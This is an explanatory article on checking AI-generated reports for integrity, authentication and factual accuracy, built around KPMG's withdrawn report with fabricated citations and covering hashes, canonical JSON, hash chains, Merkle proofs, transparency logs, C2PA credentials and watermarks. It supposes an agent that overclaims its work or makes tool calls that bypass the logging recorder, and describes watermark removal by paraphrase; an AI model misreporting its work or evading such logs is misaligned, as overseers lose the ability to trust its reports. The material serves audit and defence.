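# Checking AI-generated reports and tool outputs for integrity, authentication and factual accuracy

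## What the three checks ask and why each is needed

Verifying an AI-generated report means establishing whether people can rely on a document that a language model wrote or helped to write for the purpose they have in mind. A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text in response to a request. Companies, public bodies and researchers use these models to search for material, run calculations and draft findings, and the drafts usually look finished whether or not they are right. An integrity check tests whether the content has changed, an authentication check establishes who or what produced or vouched for it, and a factual accuracy check determines whether its statements about the world are true. A report can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two, so calling it "verified" or "trusted" doesn't make clear which checks it has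 passed.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG, a Big Four accounting and consulting firm, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. The report summarised the firm's annual study of customer experience and described, country by country, how companies were already using AI. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and other organisations disputed the report's claims about them (Business Today, 2026).

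GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* revealed the errors. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but the Financial Times verified the findings. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 referred to real sources but paraphrased the title or invented details, and 12 were too vague for anyone to tell whether a source existed. Other totals differ because they count different things. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports 40 fake titles, while GPTZero applied its label "hallucination" to 16 citations.

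The text was worse than the footnotes, with about half of the claims attached to the 45 citations appearing to be false or misattributed. KPMG also wrote, without a footnote, that the airline Emirates had a mobile chatbot named Sara that could change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant from 2023 and cannot change a booking. UBS told the Financial Times that KPMG's account of its AI systems was "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called the passage about its service "not accurate".

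If a client had downloaded the report in November 2025 and checked only where the file came from and whether anyone had tampered with it, the report would have passed both checks. KPMG had published it under its own name, and nobody has suggested that an outsider altered it. Meanwhile, trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated the report's claims, and City AM noted that ChatGPT and Gemini had begun to cite them.

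PwC was in a similar position six weeks later, when eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026) described four PwC Middle East publications with false or untraceable citations. One citation was to a study of air quality in Riyadh that investigators could not find in the journal named. PwC responded that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". According to The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026), one of those citations credited a PwC survey but linked to a news article that did not mention it.

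### Three definitions

Integrity means that the content is the same as it was at an earlier reference point, either bit for bit or in a canonical form. A canonical form is an agreed standard layout that removes unimportant differences, such as the type of line break. A claim of integrity has to state the reference point, because otherwise readers can't tell what period the claim covers.

The *data integrity* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, concerns data that nobody has altered "in an unauthorized manner", so it allows authorized changes. A definition that covers every change is better for checking a report, because the checker needs to know about a publisher's corrections as well as a forger's edits. A note in a 2007 industrial security standard, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, usefully limits the term to "constancy of and confidence in data values". The note excludes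 both the information those values represent and the trustworthiness of their source.

Authentication means establishing which person, organisation, model or machine produced or vouched for the content. NIST defines the matching property, authenticity, as data having "originated from its purported source". Whoever vouches for content may not have produced it. KPMG vouched for *Total Experience* by publishing it, but outsiders have had to infer from the pattern of errors which AI tool, if any, drafted the case studies. Security specialists also use the word "authentication" more widely. One definition, collected by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, covers both "the source and integrity of data", so a screen that displays "authenticated" may refer to one check or both.

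Factual accuracy means that what the content says about the world is true. It applies to each claim, meaning a statement that someone can check by itself, rather than to a long report as a whole, which may contain both true and false claims. Archivists worked with a similar idea well before language models. Duranti (2007) described the accuracy of a record as the "exactness and correctness" of its content, and made it depend on the author's competence and on controls over how people record and transmit the data, neither of which is visible in the finished file.

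### How software produces and protects a report

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in several steps. Asked for the average lead level in a city's tap water, an agent might open the laboratory's spreadsheet, run a calculation and write up the answer. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software called the runtime executes its requests. When the model writes a request to open the spreadsheet, the runtime opens it and returns its 300 rows. That request and its result together make up one tool call. The runtime helps the checker because it can log what actually happened, whereas the model's description of its own work is just more text it has produced.

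Three devices protect files and logs of this kind. The first is a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from data, which changes if the data change. For example, SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a value beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Anyone who recorded a report's hash can compute it again later and compare the two values to check whether the report has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who alters a file can also produce a new hash to go with it.

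A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap with a secret key. Suppose the water utility and its auditor share a key. The utility computes a code from the report and the key, and the auditor repeats the computation. The two codes match only if the report is unchanged and whoever made the code held the key. Since the auditor also holds the key and could have made the code, a MAC is poor evidence to a third party that the utility made it. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The utility signs with a private key that only it holds, and any reader can verify the signature with the matching public key, which the utility posts on its website.

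According to NIST's entry for *Integrity authentication*, a MAC or signature gives assurance that nobody has modified the data since the code or signature was created. Text that already contained errors at that point will still pass the check. The same is true of tool receipts (protected records of single tool calls) and content credentials (signed statements of a file's origin and editing history), which also use MACs or signatures.

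### The eight combinations

Each of the three checks can pass or fail, and all eight combinations can occur. Suppose that on Monday a journalist finds a report on lead in tap water, under the water utility's name, and records its hash. On Friday the journalist downloads the report again and runs the checks on the new copy. The integrity check passes if the hash matches Monday's. The authentication check passes if the file has a signature that the utility's public key verifies. The true average lead level is 4 micrograms per litre, so the accuracy check passes if the report gives that figure.

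| Integrity | Authentication | Factual accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The utility signed the report, nobody has touched it since, and it gives 4. |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The agent averaged the wrong column and wrote 40. The utility signed the report without noticing. |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | An employee leaked an unsigned draft. It is the same file as on Monday, and it gives 4. |
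| Pass | Fail | Fail | A prankster made up a report under the utility's logo, with an average of 40, and has left it alone since Monday. |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The utility found that Monday's figure of 40 was wrong, corrected it to 4 and signed the new version. |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | A member of staff retyped a table, turned 4 into 40 by a slip, and the utility signed the new version. |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | A volunteer noticed the error in Monday's report, changed 40 to 4 and reposted the file unsigned. |
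| Fail | Fail | Fail | A stranger changed 4 to 40 and reposted the file without a valid signature. |

Whether an item passes or fails any one check, the table still contains every combination of results for the other two. Even passing two checks doesn't show whether it will pass the third. The signed report with the wrong column averaged matches KPMG's situation, in which the file came from the right publisher and hadn't been altered, but contained a false figure.

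An altered file can be more accurate than the original, as in a real case similar to the utility's signed correction. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte replaced a July 2025 report for the Australian government with a version dated 26 September. The new version disclosed the use of a generative AI system. It also removed fabricated quotations attributed to a federal court judge, along with references to reports that did not exist. A hash taken in July would not match the September file, but Deloitte issued both, and the September file is more accurate on those passages.

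A file can pass authentication and still fail the integrity check, because a valid signature only rules out changes made after the utility signed, while the journalist's hash detects any change since Monday. If the utility edits the file and signs it again on Wednesday, the signature will verify but the hash won't match.

"Fail" in the authentication column means only that the check did not establish the utility as the source. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026), a survey of ways to establish where digital content comes from, describes unsigned content as "not proven false, but neither is it proven authentic". It also cautions that a signing scheme cannot stop signers from signing inauthentic data.

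People who write standards for signed data make the same separation. A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims, such as a digital degree certificate, whose issuer and integrity a computer can check. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a standard in May 2025, states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Recipients must first establish that a credential is authentic and current, then apply their own rules before relying on its claims. The standard doesn't define those rules because they vary so much between uses.

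The results can still be useful as hints. A forged report is less likely to be accurate than one its publisher signed, and a checker may sensibly look harder at figures in a file of unknown origin. But these hints don't replace checking the figures.

### How the checks depend on one another

In practice the checks still depend on each other, because each result applies only to the file that was checked. Suppose the journalist has the volunteer's repost, tests its figure against the laboratory's data and finds that 4 is correct. The utility's own version still gives 40. If the journalist now writes that the utility got its figure right, that claim is wrong, because only the repost was checked. The stranger's altered copy leads to the opposite mistake, in which the journalist accuses the utility of an error it never made. The journalist can't apply a factual check of an altered copy to the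 original until someone has compared the two.

Deloitte's replacement of the July text with the September one creates this problem without any bad intent. An official who checked every claim in the September text would still not know whether the July text, which colleagues might already have quoted, was accurate. A critic of the July text would need to check the September text before applying the same criticism to it.

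When two copies differ only in ways that do not matter, a checker can use a narrower test than a hash of the whole file. KPMG issued *Total Experience* in a global edition and several national ones, which GPTZero found to be generally identical apart from the foreword and the contact details on the back cover. The Belgian and global files would have different hashes, but a checker could extract the case studies from both and compare only that text. If it matches, a verdict on the case studies in one edition holds for the other.

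Authentication also helps with fact-checking, because a checker who knows who produced a report can ask them for the underlying data and the log of the agent's work. Those records need checking too, since comparing a report with an edited log shows only that the two documents agree. This is a good reason to check the files' integrity first. Computing a hash takes moments, while matching KPMG's condensed endnotes to real sources could involve, in GPTZero's words, "extensive detective work", which would be wasted on the wrong copy.

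### Three questions within factual accuracy

Factual accuracy is the hardest check to carry out. It helps to split it into narrower questions about whether the report matches the record of the work, whether the cited sources support the claims attached to them, and whether the claims are true.

A report is faithful if it matches the record of the work. If the runtime's log shows that the agent read 200 of the 300 rows and the agent writes that it analysed all of them, the report is unfaithful, and the sentence is an overclaim, meaning a statement of work done that the agent's own record contradicts. A report can be faithful or true without being both. An agent that never opened the spreadsheet might guess an average of 4 and be right about the water while giving a false account of its work. Another agent might report exactly what the spreadsheet contained but be wrong because the laboratory's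 instrument was out of adjustment. It is not publicly known whether KPMG's report was faithful. GPTZero's investigators suspected that someone had asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents, and that the tool had supplied them whether or not they existed, but they inferred this from the published text.

Whether the sources support the claims is something an outsider can test, and the KPMG case has unusually detailed results. GPTZero's in-house expert judged each citation twice, once on whether it correctly identified a real source and once on whether the likely source supported the passage. Leaving out the 12 citations too vague to match with anything, the two sets of labels combine like this:

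| How the citation identified its source | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| With errors, labelled "unsure" (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| With errors, labelled "hallucination" (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the text, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones. These proportions are weak evidence because the numbers are small and the labels are one company's judgement. Still, they show that a correct-looking footnote doesn't guarantee a supported claim. A checker who only confirmed that the five sources existed would have approved two passages that those sources do not support.

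A claim can also be true even if the cited source does not support it. In one of those two passages, the expert said the footnote seemed to be two paragraphs too late, which leaves open whether the claim beside it was true. The other passage, about UBS, cited a real magazine article that did not describe AI agents, but only the bank's own denial showed that the claim was false. Even a claim that its source supports can misinform the reader, because the source itself may be wrong.

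Truth can be hard to settle even when the evidence is public. KPMG wrote in *Total Experience*, citing its own research, that 55 per cent of chief executives ranked AI "as their top investment priority". Its *CEO Outlook*, published the same month, gave the figure as 71 per cent. City AM reported that KPMG had contradicted its own data, while GPTZero called the difference suspicious but said there might be a plausible explanation. The wording may explain it, since the 71 per cent had called AI "a top investment priority". More executives could well put AI among their top priorities than put it first, so the figures might both be correct. A checker would need the survey questions and answers to find out.

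## Checking that a report and its records have not been altered

The journalist in the water example could test the report's integrity on Friday because they had recorded its hash on Monday. Someone who first sees the report on Friday has no earlier hash and must get one from somebody else. The check then has four steps:

1. Obtain a reference hash by a route that the report's sender does not control, and note the date it refers to.
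2. If the reference hash covers a canonical form of the data, put the data into that form. Otherwise use the file exactly as it arrived.
3. Compute the hash with the same method, for example SHA-256.
4. Compare the two values in full.

Most of the protection comes from getting the hash by a separate route from the report. An intruder who replaces the report on the utility's website can also replace a hash posted beside it, and the two will match. Changing a hash that the regulator wrote down in July is much harder. If the checker suspects the utility itself of rewriting the report, the utility's own hash is no use, and the checker needs one from the regulator or another outsider.

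A SHA-256 value has 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and a reliable check compares all of them. If people compare only the first eight, a forger can expect to find a match by trying about four billion variants of a file, for instance with different spacing. An ordinary computer can do that, but no computer can match all 64 characters this way.

### Putting data into canonical form

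A checker can usually hash a PDF as it stands. Records that programs pass to one another are harder, because software often rewrites them without changing their meaning. Many agent logs use JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Suppose the runtime logs the result of the agent's calculation as in the first line below, and another program reads the log and saves it again as in the second:

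```
{"unit": "µg/L", "average": 4.0, "rows": 300}
{"average":4,"rows":300,"unit":"µg/L"}
```

Both lines record an average of 4 micrograms per litre over 300 rows. But the order of the names, the spacing and the way 4 is written differ, so the hashes differ too. A checker who hashed the lines as they stand could wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the result.

Canonicalisation, which means putting the data into one standard form before hashing, prevents this mistake. The scheme in Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names and writes each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. It leaves lists in their original order. Both lines above become the second line, so they have the same hash.

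The published test code for one JavaScript library, *digest test*, hashes a small object twice, with the property names in different orders, and expects a hash beginning fc9fcf9b both times. When one number in the object changes from 2 to 1, the expected hash begins 9e92e996.

Canonicalisation can also hide a change. The scheme stores numbers in a standard computer format that holds about 16 significant digits. This format cannot represent a sample number such as 9007199254740993 exactly, so software reads it as 9007199254740992. If someone changes the final 3 to a 2, the canonical hash stays the same. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing long numbers as text, which avoids the problem. Conversely, two records that look identical on screen can have different hashes, because Unicode, the standard list of characters, includes µ both as a symbol and as a Greek letter, and the scheme does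 not convert one to the other.

Implementations of the scheme also sometimes produce different hashes for the same record. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* describes this happening with Python, Go and JavaScript implementations that pass their own tests. The usual causes are rare characters in names and very large or small numbers, and the reference test suite has roughly 286,000 cases to catch them. The chapter wrongly tells readers to write exponents without a plus sign, whereas the standard's own example has 1e+30. Following that instruction would produce the wrong hash for any record containing such a number. When canonical hashes don't match, it is worth trying a second implementation before accusing anyone of tampering.

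### Why a hash printed in the report proves nothing alone

If the last line of the water report gives a SHA-256 value for the text above it, anyone who changes the text can also replace the value with one that matches the altered text.

A language model may also have invented the printed hash, since it can easily write 64 characters that look like one. A string with 63 characters or a letter g can't be a SHA-256 value, but a string in the right form may still be made up, so the checker has to recompute the hash. If the report states that the agent hashed its data, the runtime's log should also contain the call to a hashing program.

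Signatures have a similar weakness, because a forger could sign a false record with a new key and enclose the matching public key. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format for receipts that record whether software allowed an agent to use a tool. The proposal forbids checkers from relying on a public key that arrives inside the receipt unless a trusted outside source confirms it. Farley calls a signature checked with an unconfirmed key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance.

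A hash printed in a report becomes useful once the checker has verified the report by other means. For example, if the report's hash matches the regulator's reference hash, and the report contains a hash of the laboratory's spreadsheet, the checker can use the printed hash to check whether the spreadsheet has been altered.

### Linking log entries in a chain

A hash chain applies this idea to a log by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. One trusted value at the end is then enough to detect changes to anything earlier. In Farley's format, each receipt after the first contains the SHA-256 hash of the whole previous receipt, including its signature, in canonical form. Signing the same content again therefore also changes the chain.

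Suppose the water agent made 12 tool calls and the runtime recorded them in 12 chained entries. If someone edits entry 5 to hide that the agent read the wrong column, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 6. The forger can correct entry 6, but that changes its hash and breaks the link to entry 7, so the forger must correct every later entry as well.

A forger who alters an entry can rebuild all the later ones and produce a chain with no internal errors if the entries are unsigned or the forger has the signing key. The new chain's last hash will still differ from the original. A checker can detect the forgery by comparing that hash with a copy of the original obtained from outside the log, but not from the log alone.

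Checking a single entry in a chain is slow. To prove that entry 5 belongs to the chain, the utility has to hand over every entry from 5 to 12. In a log with a million entries, this could mean a great deal of data, some of it confidential.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree reduces the amount of data by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, hashing each entry gives H1 to H8. Hashing H1 together with H2 gives H12, H3 with H4 gives H34, and the remaining pairs give H56 and H78. Hashing those four values in pairs gives H1234 and H5678, and hashing these two together gives a single value called the root.

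An auditor who has obtained the root from outside now wants to check entry 3. The utility sends the entry and three sibling hashes, H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor works upwards:

1. Hash entry 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the values match, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor received it. This is called an inclusion proof, and the auditor completes it without seeing the other seven entries. The documentation for the logging software Quipu-Log, which works through an example of the same size, notes that the proof grows slowly. Doubling the log adds only one sibling hash, so a million entries need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

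The software has to follow a few conventions exactly. The common design puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the tree splits at the largest power of two below it. In a log of five, the fifth entry sits alone on the right, so its proof needs only H1234. Farley, who uses the same kind of tree to prove single fields of a receipt, warns that some software pads the tree to eight places and expects three hashes here, so it would reject a valid proof.

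Quipu-Log keeps the hashes of deleted entries, so it can still produce proofs for them. These hashes can reveal the contents of predictable entries, although the documentation states that they leak no confidential information. If an entry contains only a whole number below 100, anyone can hash all the possibilities and see which one matches. In Farley's format, each concealed field includes a salt, an extra value of at least 16 bytes that makes such guessing impractical if it is random and secret.

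### Public logs, witnesses and timestamps

Both a chain and a tree depend on a value from outside the log. A transparency log provides one by publishing its roots and letting outsiders confirm that it only adds entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a design intended to let anyone audit both the organisations that issue certificates and the logs themselves.

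Suppose the auditor noted the root, H1234, on Monday, when the log had four entries. On Friday the log has eight entries and a new root. The operator sends H5678, and the auditor hashes H1234 with it. If the result is Friday's root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order, with the new ones after them. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* calls this a consistency proof.

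Log operators can also give submitters a signed promise to include an entry. If the log later fails to produce an inclusion proof, that failure is evidence that the log isn't working correctly, according to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the same specification.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the journalist. Each log would pass every test, and the deception would be discovered only if the two people compared roots. Independent organisations called witnesses routinely make this kind of comparison. They check that each new root extends the last one they saw, then sign it. If checkers accept only roots with enough of these signatures, the operator would need the witnesses' help to maintain two versions. Witnesses do not check whether the entries are true. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes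 publishing encrypted receipts of agents' actions in logs of this kind.

Public logs also help establish dates. Whoever writes an entry can put any date in it, so Figuera relies on the time the log added the entry. An attacker who controls a service can backdate its receipts but can't change the log's time. Farley describes sending receipts to Rekor, an existing public log, for the same reason.

A trusted timestamp does the same job for a single file. A timestamping service receives the file's hash, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the file. The signed timestamp shows that the content existed by then, though it may be older. The utility could still have timestamped three versions on the same day and later shown only the one it preferred.

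### What the tests of epistemic-guard measured

Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tested a working log built from these parts. The open-source epistemic-guard software runs between an agent and its tools and records each call in a separate process. Every signed log entry includes a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and a Merkle root.

In tests Maxwell published in November 2026, the software verified all 200 inclusion proofs for a set of 200 receipts. Maxwell then altered the content of each receipt, and the software rejected all 200. Four other attempts at tampering, which included replaying an entry from another session and reordering entries, also failed. The software kept the chain in order when four processing threads simultaneously wrote a total of 100 entries.

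These are conformance tests, which check whether a program follows its design. Altering a receipt changes its SHA-256 value, so correct code should reject all 200, and a score of 199 would have pointed to a bug. The result is good evidence that the code handles these cases, but it doesn't measure how often the code would catch real forgers, who would look for an attack the tests left out.

Maxwell ran the tests on fixed local data, not live online services, and describes several limits on what the software protects against. It doesn't defend against an attacker who controls the operating system. If a tool server falsely reports success, the false result still gets a validly signed receipt. An agent that can run commands directly on the computer can bypass the recorder. Maxwell also lists attacks that the log checker rejects, including edits, reordering, duplicate call numbers and substituted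 keys, but the list doesn't include removing the newest entries.

### Errors and gaps that an intact log can contain

Like a signature, each of these methods protects data only after it is applied. A log therefore preserves any earlier mistake by the agent, as well as any edit made after the tool returns its result but before the runtime hashes it. Hashing each result as soon as it arrives, in software that the agent can't change, helps prevent such edits.

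An unaltered log may also be incomplete. Farley points out that removing receipts from the end of a chain leaves every remaining link and signature valid, and that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. A signed statement of the number of entries and the last hash, kept where the operator can't rewrite it, makes such a removal detectable. The table shows what the statement adds to checks of the water agent's 12-entry log, if an outsider received it when the log was complete.

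| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with the outside count and last hash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 5 | Mismatch at entry 6 | Mismatch at entry 6 |
| Someone removes entry 5 | Mismatch at entry 6 | Mismatch at entry 6, and the count is 11 |
| Someone removes entry 12 | No sign | The count is 11 and the last hash differs |
| Someone edits entry 5 and rebuilds the later entries | No sign | The last hash differs |
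| The agent makes a thirteenth call that the runtime never logs | No sign | No sign |

Under Farley's rules, a checker cannot report a set of receipts as complete without such a statement. The checker should report only that the available receipts are intact.

Sequence numbers help a checker notice when part of a log is missing. If the entries are numbered 1, 2 and 4, entry 3 is missing. If the runtime assigns each number when a call starts, a gap can also show that an entry was never written, for example because of a crash before the result arrived. But a call that bypasses the runtime never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

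To find a call missing from the log, the checker needs a count from a system that doesn't depend on the runtime. If the laboratory's server recorded 13 requests from the agent and the log contains 12, one is missing. The runtime's own count would repeat the omission. The server's count covers only the laboratory's own system, and services can also withhold records.

The operator of a public log can also hide entries by leaving them out of search results. In Figuera's example, a log holds 20 receipts for an agent, but the operator returns only ten. All ten have valid proofs, and the agent's owner can't tell that the others exist. The operator could sign a statement that the results are complete up to a given log size, which would at least let someone prove later that the answer was false. The owner could also download the whole log and search it, or have services send each receipt to several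 independent logs.

Receipts don't help if the agent acted without contacting any service that issues them. An empty log may mean that the agent did nothing or that its actions weren't recorded. Figuera suggests requiring regular "heartbeat" receipts from designated services, so that a gap in the log would be noticeable. An agent could still make unrecorded calls between heartbeats.

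## Establishing who or what produced the report

A report whose files are all intact can still come from an impostor. Before looking for evidence of its origin, a checker should decide whether "authenticated" means confirming the publisher, the account, the model or the machine it came from.

Suppose an employee of the water utility sends the laboratory's spreadsheet to an AI company through the utility's account. A model on one of the company's servers drafts the report, and the utility publishes it. Different evidence bears on each part of that history:

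| Authenticated as | Typical evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that published it | A signature that the utility's public key verifies | Whether a person or a model wrote the text |
| The account that requested it | The AI company's request log | Who was using the account, and whether the utility approved the text |
| The model that wrote it | A proof or fingerprint of the model's computation | Who asked for the text and who published it |
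| The machine that ran the model | A statement signed by the server's chip | Who sent the request, and whether anyone edited the text later |

The utility can sign a report whether a model or an employee wrote it, so its signature doesn't identify the writer. Proof that a particular model wrote the text doesn't show that the utility ever saw it, since anyone can ask the same model for a report in the utility's name.

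Account records are the easiest of these to obtain. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four identify their customers and log requests. But someone using a stolen account key would leave the same log entries as an authorized employee. The logs also expire, and OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default, so a checker who needs such records should ask early. Location records give the region that received and routed a request, but don't identify the hardware that ran it.

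### Verifying a signature

The utility's public key verifies its signatures, but a checker first has to know that the key belongs to the utility. A certificate makes that link. It contains a name and a public key, and it carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that checks applicants' identities. A trust list names the authorities that the checker's software accepts. Verification then has five steps:

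1. Use the public key in the certificate to verify the signature on the report. If it verifies, the signer held the matching private key and nobody has changed the content since.
2. Compare the name on the certificate with the name of the expected signer.
3. Verify the authority's signature on the certificate and find the authority on the trust list. If one authority vouches for another, follow the chain until it reaches one on the list.
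4. Check that the certificate was in date when the utility signed.
5. Check that the authority has not revoked the certificate, which means withdrawing it early, for example because someone stole the private key.

Looking up the authority protects against homemade certificates. A forger can make a certificate with the utility's name in it, and the signature on the report will still verify. Farley describes the same weakness in keys that arrive inside a receipt. Comparing the names protects against a genuine certificate that belongs to someone else, such as a company the forger has registered as "City Water Reports".

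If the utility's certificate expired in December and an auditor opens the report in March, the auditor can't tell from the signature alone whether the utility signed before it expired. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a trusted timestamp lets a checker confirm that the certificate was valid at signing, even if it has since expired or the authority has revoked it. C2PA, a coalition that publishes a standard for signing media files, also lets authorities use timestamps to revoke only some of a signer's signatures, so a key stolen in June need not invalidate a report signed in May.

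Some flaws affect every signature from the first one on, so the issuing authority has to revoke all the certificates. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw and got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available validation tools still accepted the signed images because they did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced the check, the images failed. A checker should therefore find out whether the software checked for revocation before relying on a "valid" result.

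The result also depends on when the software checked the certificate's status. C2PA recommends storing that status in the file at the time of signing, so that later readers don't need to look it up online. A status stored before Nikon discovered the flaw would have shown a good certificate, so only a new online query could have revealed the problem.

None of this works for a MAC, since anyone who can check one can also forge one. If the AI company and the utility share a key, the utility can trust a valid code because it knows it didn't make the code, but a regulator can't tell which of them did. Giving the regulator the key wouldn't help, because the regulator could then forge codes too.

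### What content credentials contain

OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach content credentials in C2PA's format to AI-generated content. The signed record inside a credential is called a manifest, and C2PA (2025) describes its three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which ties those statements to the signer; and a signature, which protects the whole. Every manifest must include an assertion about actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that binds the manifest to the file. A manifest can also list "ingredients", including earlier versions of the file and the prompt that someone gave an AI system.

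In a manifest for the water report, the signer could therefore assert that a named program created the file with AI on 3 March from a particular spreadsheet. C2PA states that credentials do not establish whether the information is "true", and that validation covers only its form, its integrity and whether the signer is on a trust list. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026), puts the checks in much the same order as the five steps above: signature, timestamp and revocation, then the assertions, the ingredients and the file's content.

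The signer may not be the organisation a reader expects. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, explains that under C2PA's current rules the software or device signs the manifest. A publisher that wants to vouch for the content adds an identity assertion and signs it with a second certificate. If the water report has only the first signature, the checker knows which program made the file but not whether the utility stands behind it. Publishers may be slow to adopt the second signature. In July 2026, IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for its recommended method, although a suitable certificate costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars a year.

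Publishers may also have good reasons to leave information out. A photograph's credentials can reveal where and when a source took it, so IPTC advises news organisations to remove them before publication and attach new ones containing only what they are willing to vouch for. So a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that nobody used it.

### Credentials in text and documents

C2PA began with images but now supports PDFs, ebooks and text. A PDF has room for a manifest inside the file, whereas plain text consists only of characters. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in version 2.4 of the specification:

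- For plain text, software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them at the end.
- For source code and similar files, it puts a marked block in a comment or header. The block contains the manifest or a link to it.
- For web pages, it puts the manifest or a link in the part of the page that browsers don't display.

Software can also keep the manifest in a separate file or an online database. The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, but they don't help much with excerpts. A reader who copies the first three paragraphs of the water report won't get the credential. Copying only the last paragraph may include it, but the hash will no longer match the text.

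Specialists in Unicode, the standard that defines the invisible characters, have also objected to this use of them. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told Unicode's technical committee that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules for them. They accepted that it was unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. They suggested that the urgency came from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. The practical risk for a checker is that a program that removes stray characters from text will also remove the credential.

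### When a platform removes the credential

Many platforms remove credentials with no intent to deceive, often when they resize or convert a file. LinkedIn displays a "cr" mark on images with valid credentials, but IPTC notes that the displayed copy no longer contains them, so a reader who downloads it can't repeat the check. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will eventually be a warning sign, but too many genuine files still lack one, so the checker should treat the origin of a file without credentials as unknown.

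The simplest remedy is to get the original from the publisher. Otherwise, software may be able to find a stored copy of the manifest in an online database by using an identifier hidden in the content or a fingerprint (a value computed from the content's visible or audible features). A fingerprint search can also return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. Even the right manifest won't show that the downloaded copy is unaltered, because the copy's hash has changed.

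### Watermarks and contradictory credentials

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can remain when a credential is lost. To watermark text, a generator chooses among suitable words in a way that leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find. A detected watermark is evidence that a particular generator produced the content, but it doesn't identify the person who requested the text or an organisation that vouches for it.

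Evidence of origin is weaker for text than for images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* points out that another AI model can remove a text's watermark in seconds by paraphrasing it. Attackers can also imitate a watermark to make human writing look AI-generated. Detectors mistake human writing for AI writing, and AI writing for human, even when nobody is trying to fool them.

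Watermarks are more useful together with credentials, because each can expose a gap in the other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with AI, watermarked them, and then produced versions whose credentials described an ordinary edit and omitted the AI origin. The signatures were valid and the watermarks were detectable, so each check passed when run alone. The researchers argue that C2PA's specification permits this omission, and they knew of no deployed system that compared the two results.

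Their own joint check raises an alarm when a valid credential does not disclose AI use and a detector finds an AI watermark. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including versions that the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded to resemble screenshots. The test conditions were favourable, because all the images derived from the same 500 and the researchers were looking for a watermark they had added themselves. They also signed with a homemade certificate, which a validator that requires C2PA's trust list would reject. The check would raise no alarm for an AI image without a watermark or for a paraphrased report.

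### Proving which model ran

People who use a model through an online service see its name and its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, skipping some of the calculations or returning an old answer to a similar question. A signed receipt from the provider does little to rule these out, because the provider is the party under suspicion.

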